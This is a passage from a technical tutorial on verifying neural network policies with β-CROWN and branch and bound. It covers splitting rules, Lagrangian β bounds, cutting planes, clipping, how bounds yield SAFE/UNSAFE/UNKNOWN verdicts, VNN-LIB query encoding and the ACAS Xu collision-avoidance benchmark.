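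On larger problems, the choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. Halving every input range once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs. A policy with eight inputs needs only 256 boxes, but an image with 3,072 input values needs far too many to check. Wang and colleagues therefore split neurons in their image classifiers, while Li and colleagues split the input box for control problems, which usually have few state variables.

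The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once, tens of thousands according to Li and colleagues. This parallelism is a large part of why the method is fast. It is also why a bound that takes little compute is so valuable. A linear programming solver would give a tighter bound on each piece, but it is hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Choosing the next split

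The simplest way to split an input box is to halve its longest edge. Li and colleagues usually prefer to take the linear bound a·x + b that the program has just computed and halve the range of the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), the absolute value of its coefficient times the width of its range.

The two rules choose different inputs to split on the right half of the example box, where the bound was 1.53 + x₁/3. The longest-edge rule halves the range of x₂, which lowers the limit to 1.7. The coefficient rule scores x₁ at ⅓ and x₂ at 0, so it splits at x₁ = ½, which gives a limit of 1.5 for the left piece and 1.6 for the right. Proving π ≤ 1.3 on the whole box takes 28 boxes with the longest-edge rule and 22 with the coefficient rule, while splitting neurons takes four pieces. The coefficient rule isn't always better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it can't determine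 the first split, because the bound on the whole box is the constant 2.2 and both scores are zero.

BaBSR, a widely used rule for choosing which neuron to split, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds after each split, and picks the best one. FSB needs more computation per split but usually fewer splits. On one set of properties, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on average with BaBSR and 118 seconds with FSB.

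Both rules evaluate only one split at a time, so they can undervalue splits that help only in combination. In the example policy, splitting either neuron alone leaves the limit at 2.2, but splitting both makes it exact. The order doesn't matter here because there are only two neurons. With hundreds of neurons, a rule could pass over such a pair in favour of splits that each bring a small gain.

### Beta

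The four neuron cases gave the right upper limit even though the calculation never used the conditions that define them. Without those conditions, however, the lower limit is too loose. When both neurons are on, π = 0.2 + x₁, and its smallest value over the box is −0.8, at x₁ = −1. But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ = −2 there, so the neurons can't both be on at that input. The other three cases also give −0.8, which is worse than the lower limit of 0.2 already found with α. The program can keep the old limit, since it is valid for every case, but in a harder problem it would have split because the old limit wasn't good enough.

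β-CROWN brings the conditions back into the bound. With both neurons on, z₁ and z₂ are at least zero, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the expression:

π(x) ≥ 0.2 + x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂) = 0.2 + (1 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ + (β₂ − β₁)x₂.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is

0.2 − |1 − β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ − β₂|.

With β₁ = β₂ = 0 this is −0.8 again. With β₁ = β₂ = ½ both variables cancel and the limit is 0.2. The other cases work the same way, except that a neuron fixed off has z ≤ 0, so we add its multiple instead of subtracting it.

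This is the formula for α with 1 − β in place of α, and the reason can be seen in the lower lines. For an unsplit neuron, the line αz is valid for slopes between 0 and 1. If the neuron is on, z is never negative, so the line only has to stay below ReLU(z) to the right of zero. Any slope 1 − β with β ≥ 0 works, including negative slopes. If the neuron is off, the line only has to stay below zero on the left, so any slope β ≥ 0 works. Splitting a neuron therefore makes more lower lines valid, and β determines which one is used.

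### The general formula and why any beta is sound

Suppose we want the smallest value of a linear function ℓ(x) over a box X, but only over inputs that satisfy certain splits. Let σⱼ be 1 if neuron j is fixed on and −1 if it is fixed off, so that every split reads σⱼzⱼ(x) ≥ 0. Now consider the Lagrangian,

ℓ(x) − Σ βⱼσⱼzⱼ(x), with every βⱼ ≥ 0.

For a fixed x, look for the β that makes this as large as possible. If x satisfies all the splits, the best choice is β = 0, which gives ℓ(x). If x violates a split, the corresponding term is positive and grows without limit as βⱼ grows. Minimising over x therefore avoids all the forbidden inputs, and the constrained minimum equals

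min over x of max over β of [ℓ(x) − Σ βⱼσⱼzⱼ(x)].

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum can only lower the result. This inequality is called weak duality, and it gives

constrained minimum ≥ max over β of min over x of [ℓ(x) − Σ βⱼσⱼzⱼ(x)].

The exchange is useful because the inner minimum is now over a plain box, where it has a closed form.

Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, even if it doesn't attain the maximum. On inputs that satisfy the splits, every term βⱼσⱼzⱼ(x) is at least zero, so subtracting these terms from ℓ(x) gives a value no larger than ℓ(x). Minimising over the whole box instead of only those inputs cannot raise the minimum. A badly chosen β makes the bound loose, as a badly chosen α does.

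In a deeper network, zⱼ isn't a linear function of the input, but the backward calculation takes care of this. When it reaches a layer with split neurons, it treats each neuron that is on as z and each neuron that is off as 0. It then adds the β terms to the coefficients of the pre-activations and carries on towards the input. In matrix form, one round of the calculation becomes

A⁽ⁱ⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ⁱ⁾ + βᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾) W⁽ⁱ⁾,

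where S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron fixed on, +1 for one fixed off, and 0 for one that is not split. The only change from CROWN is the added term βᵀS. At the input, the result has the form (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c. For a box with centre x₀ and half-widths rᵢ, the lower bound is then

g(β) = (a + Pβ)·x₀ − Σ rᵢ|(a + Pβ)ᵢ| + q·β + c.

For the example with both neurons on, a = (1, 0), c = 0.2, q = 0, and P has the rows (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). With x₀ = 0 and both half-widths equal to 1, these values reproduce the formula above.

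The program tunes α and β together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that, for given pre-activation bounds, the best α and β achieve the same bound as a linear programming solver would with the triangle relaxation and all the splits. Gradient ascent may stop short of that optimum. Unlike the solver, however, the method can also tighten the pre-activation bounds during the same search, which improves the relaxation itself. This was too slow to repeat for every piece, so Wang and colleagues computed the pre-activation bounds once at the start and afterwards updated only those of the neurons they split. As a result, the bounds on each piece are looser than they could be, but the program can process far more pieces.

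### Contradictory splits

Some combinations of splits contain no input. For example, in the part of the example box with x₁ between ½ and 1, the two neurons cannot both be off, because that would require z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ to be at most zero. A verifier that ignores the split conditions still computes the minimum of 0.2 − x₁ for this case and gets −0.8, so the case stays open. Both neurons are already split, so there are no neuron splits left to try.

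With β₁ = β₂ = β, the bound for this case becomes

0.2 − x₁ + β(z₁ + z₂) = 0.2 + (2β − 1)x₁.

For β ≥ ½ its minimum is at x₁ = ½, where it equals β − 0.3, which grows without limit as β grows. At β = 2 the minimum is 1.7, more than the policy outputs anywhere in the box, so the case must be empty. In general, by duality, a contradiction among linear constraints makes the best lower bound infinite. The program can detect the contradiction when the lower bound exceeds a known upper bound on the minimum. Usually it doesn't need to, because it discards a case as soon as the bound is high enough to prove the property, whether or not the case is empty.

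### When the procedure is complete

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, the program splits every unstable neuron. Each resulting subproblem then has no relaxation left and no α to choose. Its bound is concave in β, and gradient ascent with a suitable step-size rule converges to the subproblem's exact minimum. The smallest of these minima is the true minimum over the box.

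The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The activations are ReLUs or other functions made of straight pieces.
- The program may go on splitting until no unstable neuron is left.
- It solves each fully split case exactly.
- It has unlimited time and memory, and computes in exact arithmetic.

Real runs don't meet all of them. The published algorithm also stops when its list of open pieces reaches a maximum length or when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues note that the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time well before it has split every neuron. If the program stops early, it can still report the smallest lower bound over all its pieces, which is sound at every stage.

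Splitting the box, however, may never finish if the worst case lies exactly at the limit, as with π ≤ 1.2. It works whenever the property holds with some margin, because small enough boxes make the relaxation as tight as necessary.

For small networks, the tool has a third option, mixed integer programming, according to the team's description in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. A commercial solver treats the on/off states as binary variables, starting from α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds.

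### Speed in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three image classifiers, with 100 robustness properties per classifier and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting with a linear programming solver (BaBSR) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
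| Splitting with CROWN, no β (*Fast and Complete*) | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On the base network, the solver-based method examined about 1,000 branches per property, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 in a twentieth of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier publications. Still, hardware alone probably doesn't explain such large differences, and the comparison with *Fast and Complete* suggests that β and the better splitting rule both contributed.

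These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since later additions have improved the tool considerably. All the tests were on image classifiers, and Wang and colleagues listed guarantees for deep reinforcement learning as a direction for future work.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that there is a limit to how tight a relaxation can be if it treats each neuron separately, so a better ReLU relaxation of this kind cannot always replace splitting.

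Better slopes can't lower the example policy's upper bound of 2.2. For given pre-activation bounds, α-CROWN with the best slopes only matches the triangle relaxation, which also gives 2.2. Over the range from −2 to 2, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron with this range can be tighter. At the origin both pre-activations are 0, and the triangle allows a neuron with pre-activation 0 to output anything from 0 to 1. If both neurons output 1, the command is 2.2, although the true command at the origin is 0.2.

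A tighter bound needs information about both neurons together. For example, every input in the box satisfies

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 1 + x₁,

because the left-hand side equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Adding this single inequality to the relaxation gives π ≤ 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, the exact limit, without any splitting.

Earlier verifiers used relaxations of several neurons at once or semidefinite programming, a more powerful and much slower kind of optimisation. β-CROWN is still subject to the barrier on each piece, but it can bound a huge number of pieces in the time the other methods take to compute one bound. Wang and colleagues used it to verify 70.5% of the test images for an adversarially trained digit classifier, in an average of 21 seconds each. PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, verified 44.5% in 136 seconds each. A semidefinite method verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per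 image. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the classifier was wrong or an attack had succeeded on the other 23.5% of the images. Computing many quick bounds worked better here than computing one slow bound, though this depends on the pieces being easy enough to settle in the time available.

### Cutting planes

The inequality above is a cutting plane, or cut. It came from working out the policy by hand, which isn't an option for a real network.

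*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* presents GCP-CROWN, which accepts any set of valid cuts and gives each one a non-negative multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The bound is sound for every choice of multipliers, and the calculation still runs on a graphics processor. A mixed integer programming solver generates the cuts as a normal part of solving. They can involve a neuron's pre-activation, its output, and an indicator that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For large networks, the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts.

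Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take the cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the program has proved the property for all inputs at which neurons A and B are both off. From then on it only needs to search inputs at which at least one of them is on. With indicators s_A and s_B, this is the cut

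s_A + s_B ≥ 1.

If the proved case has both neurons on, the cut is s_A + s_B ≤ 1. In general, the sum of the indicators for neurons fixed on, minus the sum for those fixed off, is at most the number fixed on minus one. The cut excludes real inputs, but only those already covered by a proof. An ordinary search would use the result only to close that branch, but the cut can also tighten the bounds in every other branch.

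A cut with many neurons is often too weak to lower the bound. The relaxation lets indicators take fractional values, and at the origin of the example policy, where the bound of 2.2 arises, both indicators are ½. These values satisfy every two-neuron cut of the kind just described, so none of them lowers the bound. The method, called BICCOS, therefore tries to shorten its cuts. It scores how much each split contributed to a proof, drops the splits that seem unnecessary, and checks whether the proof still holds. If fixing B alone is enough, the cut determines the state of B everywhere else. BICCOS also explores many shallow search trees before the main search, solely to collect cuts.

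In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on sets of robustness properties for image classifiers. The table gives the number of properties each method proved. The last column gives an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
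| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | – | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | – | 138 | 144 | 157 |

On oval22, BICCOS performed as well as the solver's cuts in half the average time, 32 seconds instead of 64. On the two largest benchmarks, which have no GCP-CROWN results, it verified only two or three more properties than β-CROWN. Cuts seem to help most on small, difficult networks.

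### Splitting functions other than ReLU

A sine or a product has no on/off state, so fixing neuron states can't make it linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, which splits the range of an input z to such an operation at a chosen point s, into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. For ReLU, the natural choice is s = 0, which gives ordinary neuron splitting.

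For sin(z) with z between 0 and π, the chord between the endpoints is the constant 0, which is 1 below the curve at π/2. After a split at π/2, the chord on each side is at most about 0.21 below the curve. More splits would reduce the gap further, but no finite number removes it, so the completeness theorem for ReLU networks doesn't apply.

One benchmark for this kind of splitting uses a small vision transformer, an image classifier that contains products and softmax operations. Zhou and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that the existing method proved 59% of the benchmark's properties in an average of 22 seconds, and that clipping raised the share to 61% and cut the average time to 11 seconds.

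### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails to prove the property on a whole box often still proves it on part of the box. Suppose we want to show that the example policy never exceeds 1.7. On the right half of the box the bound was 1.53 + x₁/3, which is at most 1.7 wherever x₁ ≤ ½, so only inputs with x₁ between ½ and 1 still need checking. The program can shrink the box to that range and compute a new bound of 1.6, which completes the proof for this half. The ordinary procedure keeps only the bound's maximum on this half, 1.87, so it can't shrink the box this way.

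Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Given a linear condition that the remaining input points must satisfy, it finds the smallest box that contains them. For a single condition, a simple formula gives each new limit of the box by setting all the other coordinates to the values that make the condition easiest to satisfy and solving for the remaining one. Neuron splits also supply conditions, because the linear bounds on a split neuron's pre-activation turn the split into a condition on the input.

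The smallest box containing the remaining inputs is sometimes no smaller than the original. The condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts off half of the example box, but each input can still take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping uses the condition directly to tighten a neuron's bounds. Suppose a later neuron has the linear lower bound 2x₁ + x₂, whose minimum over the whole box is −3. Where the condition holds, we can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 and still have a lower bound. Choosing β = 1 leaves x₁, whose minimum is −1, so the neuron's lower limit rises from −3 to −1.

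With one condition, the best β is always 0 or a value that makes one of the coefficients zero, unless the piece is empty. The program sorts these values and finds the best one exactly, without gradient ascent. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test against a leading commercial solver limited to ten iterations, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 for the solver, with similar accuracy. This speed makes it practical to improve the pre-activation bounds during the search. β-CROWN allowed this in theory, but it had been too slow.

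The 96% reduction in subproblems comes from a benchmark of neural network controllers, where complete clipping reduced the total from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took more work. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping alone was faster there, at 1,194 seconds.

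The advantage was clearest on very hard problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove a stability condition for a neural network controller of a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Without clipping, the tool did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping completed the proof in about 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours and almost 1.5 billion subproblems.

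## How bounds and a threshold give SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN

Suppose the example policy's evasive command must have at least strength τ everywhere in the box. The requirement is π(x) ≥ τ for every x in the region. The verifier supplies a certified lower bound L and a certified upper bound U, so L ≤ π(x) ≤ U throughout the region. Two comparisons can settle the question:

- If L ≥ τ, every output reaches the threshold, and the policy is SAFE on the region.
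- If U < τ, no output reaches the threshold, and every input in the region is unsafe.

If L < τ ≤ U, the bounds alone decide nothing. The verdict is then UNKNOWN, unless someone finds a counterexample.

With a threshold of τ = 0.1, CROWN with fixed slopes bounds the output between −0.8 and 2.2, so the verdict is UNKNOWN. Tuning α raises the lower bound L to 0.2, which is above τ, so the verdict becomes SAFE even though the policy has not changed.

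With τ = 1.3, the fixed-slope bounds again lie on both sides of the threshold. Tuning α doesn't change U here, but splitting both neurons lowers it to 1.2. No input in the box gives a value as high as 1.3, so the policy is unsafe everywhere in the box.

With τ = 0.5, tightening the bounds on the whole box cannot give a verdict. The true output range is 0.2 to 1.2, so every sound L is at most 0.2 and every sound U is at least 1.2, and neither comparison with τ can succeed. Running the policy once on the input (0, 0) gives 0.2, which is below τ, so this input is a counterexample.

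| Threshold τ | With L = −0.8 and U = 2.2 | With L = 0.2 and U = 1.2 | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | undecided | L ≥ τ | SAFE |
| 0.5 | undecided | undecided | UNSAFE, by the counterexample (0, 0) |
| 1.3 | undecided | U < τ | UNSAFE at every input |

Bounds on part of the box can still refute the requirement at τ = 0.5. If both inputs run only from −0.1 to 0.1, the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 0.1, and CROWN's upper bound on the output is 0.4. This is below τ, so every input in this small square is a counterexample.

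### Unsafe somewhere and unsafe everywhere

At τ = 0.5, the inputs that violate the requirement are those with |x₁| and |x₂| both below 0.3, which make up 9% of the box. At τ = 1.3, every input in the box violates it. UNSAFE is the right verdict in both cases because the requirement is false, but the verdict doesn't indicate how much of the box violates it.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives two definitions of a violation. Under the satisfiability definition, a policy violates the property if and only if some input in the region gives an unsafe output. Under the reachability definition, the verifier first computes a set that contains every possible output, and the policy violates the property if and only if this whole set is unsafe. For a single output with bounds L and U, the whole set is unsafe when U < τ.

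The survey presents these as two definitions of the same problem, but they give different results at τ = 0.5. Under the satisfiability definition, (0, 0) is a violation, while under the reachability definition there are no violations. "No violation" in the reachability sense doesn't mean "safe", since any policy passes that test if the bounds are loose enough. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too coarse to certify or refute a property, so their reachability method needs a third answer, which the definition doesn't provide.

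*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes alpha-beta-CROWN as a function that takes a network, an input box, a set of allowed outputs and a time limit. It returns "true" if every input in the box gives an allowed output, "false" if at least one input does not, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which.

To check whether the policy is unsafe everywhere in the box, a user can test the reverse claim, that π(x) < τ for every x in the box. The program can prove this at τ = 1.3. At τ = 0.5 it finds counterexamples to both claims. For example, (0, 0) has output 0.2, which refutes π(x) ≥ τ, and (1, 0) has output 1.2, which refutes π(x) < τ, so the box contains both safe and unsafe inputs.

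The extra query helps diagnose failures. If a policy fails on 9% of a region, it may need more training there. If it fails on all of a region where it does well in simulation, I would first suspect the specification, which may have a wrong sign or input limits in the wrong units. Units are easy to get wrong. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example with aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the script has to rescale both the network's weights and the input limits before it can use the settings that the tool's developers recommend.

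### Why a low lower bound never proves a violation

The lower bound L = −0.8 means that the command never falls below −0.8, but the command may not reach that value. Its true minimum here is 0.2, and the difference of 1 comes entirely from the relaxation.

The input that minimizes the linear lower bound may not be a counterexample. With both slopes at 0, the lower bound is 0.2 − x₁, which reaches −0.8 at x₁ = 1. The policy's actual output there is 1.2, its highest value in the box. A verifier can still test such an input, since running the policy once takes almost no time, but it is a counterexample only if the policy's actual output violates the threshold.

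Likewise, an upper bound U ≥ τ doesn't prove that any output reaches the threshold. To refute "for every x", the verifier needs either an actual input that fails or an upper bound below τ on some non-empty part of the region.

### The order of work

Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence for control problems, which starts with an attempt to refute the property.

1. The program searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent. It starts from a large batch of inputs, moves each one in the direction that lowers the safety margin, and puts any input that has left the box back inside. If it finds a violation, it stops and reports "falsified".
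2. Otherwise it runs one bounding pass without splitting. If the bounds prove the property, it reports "verified". If not, it keeps the pre-activation bounds for the next stage.
3. It then runs branch and bound, and keeps searching for counterexamples inside the smaller pieces, where they may be easier to find. If the time limit passes before it has settled every piece, it reports "unknown".

For the example policy at τ = 0.5, a search that starts at (0.8, 0.1) lowers x₁, because the output there is 0.2 + x₁. After six steps of 0.1 it reaches (0.2, 0.1), where the output is 0.4, below τ. At τ = 1.3 every starting point is a counterexample, so the program stops without establishing that the whole box is unsafe.

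At τ = 0.1, the search finds no counterexample, and the bounding pass proves the property if it includes tuning α. Proving a cap on the command, such as π(x) ≤ 1.3, requires the third stage, splitting. No counterexample exists, but the single bounding pass gives an upper bound of 2.2, which is too loose to prove the cap.

The search can miss violations. For example, the three-neuron spike from the beginning is flat outside its narrow interval, so its gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

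The order of these stages can be configured. The developers' settings for the collision-avoidance networks, which MathWorks reproduces, turn off the separate bounding pass and set the gradient search to "after", with 10,000 restarts. The preliminary pass is presumably unnecessary because these networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box is quick. In exact arithmetic, the order can't change SAFE to UNSAFE, because a proof and a counterexample can't both exist, but it can determine whether the program reaches an answer before time runs out.

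The default time limit in alpha-beta-CROWN is 360 seconds, according to Li and colleagues. CTRAIN, a research package that calls the tool, uses a default of 600 seconds. An "unknown" result therefore means little without its time limit.

A "falsified" result is much easier to check than a "verified" one. Anyone with the network can run it on the reported input. VNN-COMP relies on this when tools disagree, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*: the tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports for it and compute the output themselves. (Alpha-beta-CROWN placed first again that year.)

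### Writing the question as a VNN-LIB file

VNN-LIB is the competition's standard language for specifications. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave it a formal grammar and a precise meaning. A query declares a network and lists assertions about its inputs and outputs, and the solver must decide whether some input makes all the assertions true. The query is satisfiable ("sat") if such an input exists, in which case the solver returns it, and unsatisfiable ("unsat") otherwise.

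A safety query therefore has to describe the violation. For the example policy with τ = 0.1, the file contains the following, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.1))
```

The first four assertions describe the box, and the last one describes an unsafe command. With the type "real", the solver can treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. The correct answer is "unsat", which means SAFE.

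The tool's own Python interface takes the opposite inequality. The user writes the condition to prove, in this case `y[0] > 0.1`, and the program reports whether it holds.

| Verdict | Python interface | VNN-LIB query |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | verified | unsat |
| UNSAFE for at least one input | falsified | sat, with the input |
| UNKNOWN | unknown | unknown or timeout |

If a VNN-LIB file asserts the safe condition instead of the unsafe one, an unsafe policy can appear to be proved safe. At τ = 1.3, the assertion `(>= Y[0] 1.3)` makes the query unsatisfiable because no command is that strong. Someone who reads "unsat" as "proved safe" would then approve a policy that fails at every input. At τ = 0.5, the correct and reversed queries both give "sat", so a test at that threshold wouldn't expose the error. A better test uses a threshold with an obvious answer, such as τ = −10, where the correct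 query must give "unsat" and the reversed one gives "sat".

### Comparing the scores of several actions

When a policy takes the action with the highest score, the verifier has to compare scores. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, an unsafe action scores 2x, and a safe one scores 2x + 0.5. The safe action always scores 0.5 higher.

Bounding the scores separately doesn't show this. The unsafe action's score ranges from −2 to 2 and the safe action's from −1.5 to 2.5. Both ranges are exact, but they overlap almost completely because they don't account for both scores depending on the same x.

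The remedy is the same as for interval bounds, which is to subtract first and bound the difference:

(2x + 0.5) − 2x = 0.5.

One calculation then proves the property without splitting. Separate ranges prove which action wins only if they don't overlap. Splitting would achieve this, but each piece would have to be narrower than 0.25, so this one-dimensional problem would need at least nine pieces.

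For k actions, showing that one particular action always wins takes k − 1 differences, and all of them must be positive. The navigation robot's rule is less strict, because either turn may beat forward. The violation has the opposite logical form, because negating a condition turns AND into OR and OR into AND:

| Rule | Condition to prove | Violation for VNN-LIB |
|---|---|---|
| Left must win | y₁ > y₀ and y₁ > y₂ | y₀ ≥ y₁ or y₂ ≥ y₁ |
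| Forward must not win | y₁ > y₀ or y₂ > y₀ | y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂ |

Robustness has the same form as the rule that left must score highest. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, a competition file for robustness lists the wrong classes and joins them with OR, because the property fails if any one of them outscores the correct class.

### How the program handles AND and OR

The program treats each part of an AND condition as a separate problem and completes the proof once it has proved every part on every piece of the region. Requiring the next state to stay inside a box is an AND condition with 2n parts, a lower and an upper limit for each of the n state variables.

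For an OR condition, the program bounds all the parts together as a vector. It can close a piece of the region as soon as one part has a positive lower bound on that piece. Suppose the robot's two differences are

y₁ − y₀ = 0.1 + x and y₂ − y₀ = 0.1 − x,

with x between −1 and 1. At least one of them is always 0.1 or more, so forward never wins. But on the whole range each difference can fall to −0.9, so neither lower bound is positive. After a split at x = 0, left beats forward on the right half and right beats forward on the left half, which completes the proof.

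The single margin introduced at the start, max(y₁, y₂) − y₀, doesn't need the split. Written with a ReLU, it is 0.1 − x + ReLU(2x), and a slope of α = ½ gives the lower bound 0.1 − x + x = 0.1. The lower line of the ReLU can blend the two actions, whereas the vector form requires one action to be better on a whole piece. But the extra ReLU is another neuron to relax, so I don't expect this form to be better in every problem.

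Any mixture of AND and OR can be rewritten as a list of OR conditions that must all hold, and Li and colleagues use this form for the general case. It suits the competition's file format, which describes violations as alternatives joined by OR, each a group of conditions joined by AND. Negating such a description gives exactly this form.

OR also gets around the restriction that the input region must be a box. An implication "if A, then B" is the same as "not A, or B". Suppose the example policy has to output at least 0.6 only where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which is a triangle in one corner of the box. The program can check the condition

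1 − x₁ − x₂ > 0 or π(x) − 0.6 > 0

over the whole box. Inputs outside the triangle satisfy the first part automatically. Inside it, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is at least ½, so the policy outputs at least 0.7 and the condition holds.

### When the margin is exactly zero

At τ = 0.2, the example policy meets the requirement π(x) ≥ τ with zero margin, because its output at the origin is exactly 0.2. The lower bound L = 0.2 proves that the policy is SAFE. If the requirement were π(x) > 0.2, the origin would be a counterexample.

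The tool's Python interface accepts only < and > in output conditions. A user who wants π(x) ≥ 0.2 can ask for π(x) > 0.2 − 10⁻⁶ instead, which is provable but slightly weaker than the original requirement. Li and colleagues use a tolerance of this size in one of their stability examples. If the tool proves π(x) > τ, that is also enough, since it implies π(x) ≥ τ.

For action scores, a margin of zero is a tie, and whether the tie is safe depends on how the software breaks it. NumPy's argmax, for example, returns the first of any equal maxima. The robot's forward score comes first, so a tie between forward and left would send the robot into the obstacle. In that case the safe condition must be a strict inequality, and the violation must include equality, as in the table above.

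VNN-COMP changed its rules for such borderline cases in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property, another could refute the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct. The origin would be such a case at τ = 0.2, because it isn't a violation but would become one if the threshold rose at all.

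Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must lie in the specified region, with no tolerance. If its output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can show that a competing "unsat" was wrong. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, since small numerical differences between programs shouldn't be penalised, but its answer can't count against another tool's proof.

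### What to do about UNKNOWN

The true minimum output lies between the lower bound L and p, the smallest output the search has found. The answer is SAFE if L ≥ τ and UNSAFE if p < τ. If L < τ ≤ p, the answer is UNKNOWN until the user raises L to at least τ or finds an output below τ.

If an inconclusive run ends with L = 0.05 at τ = 0.1, the user might find that this weaker guarantee is enough. Otherwise, the remedy depends on the cause:

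- The bounds may be too loose. If p is well above τ and L is far below it, this is the most likely explanation. The user can tune α, allow splitting, add cutting planes, or bound a difference instead of separate scores. It is also worth checking the settings, since limiting branch and bound to one iteration returns the plain CROWN bound.
- The time limit may be too short. Apart from raising it or using a faster graphics processor, the user can switch between splitting inputs and splitting neurons. Another option is to divide the region by hand and verify the parts separately. Every part that comes back SAFE has a valid certificate, even if others remain open.
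- A violation may exist that the search has missed. More restarts help, as does searching inside the pieces that branch and bound has not yet closed.
- The true minimum may be equal or very close to τ. Splitting the input box may then never finish, and a small tolerance on the threshold is usually the practical solution.
- The region may include states that can't occur, such as a robot at full speed with its brakes locked. The user can shrink the box or exclude those states with an implication, but has to justify the exclusion separately, because the certificate no longer covers them.
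- The network itself may be hard to bound. Retraining with the verifier's bounds in the objective can help. For a simulated quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that this gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Retraining produces a different policy, however, so its performance needs testing again and any earlier certificate no longer applies.

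## Trained policies put to the test, from ACAS Xu to LunarLander

The best-known test case for policy verifiers is a set of 45 small networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for an aircraft's onboard hardware. The networks imitate the table in less than 3 MB. They are policies, although they were trained on the table's entries rather than by trial and error.

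Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3° per second. Unlike the navigation robot, the aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

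Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced Reluplex in 2017. Property 3 covers a head-on encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction to the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
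| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 to 1,200 ft/s |

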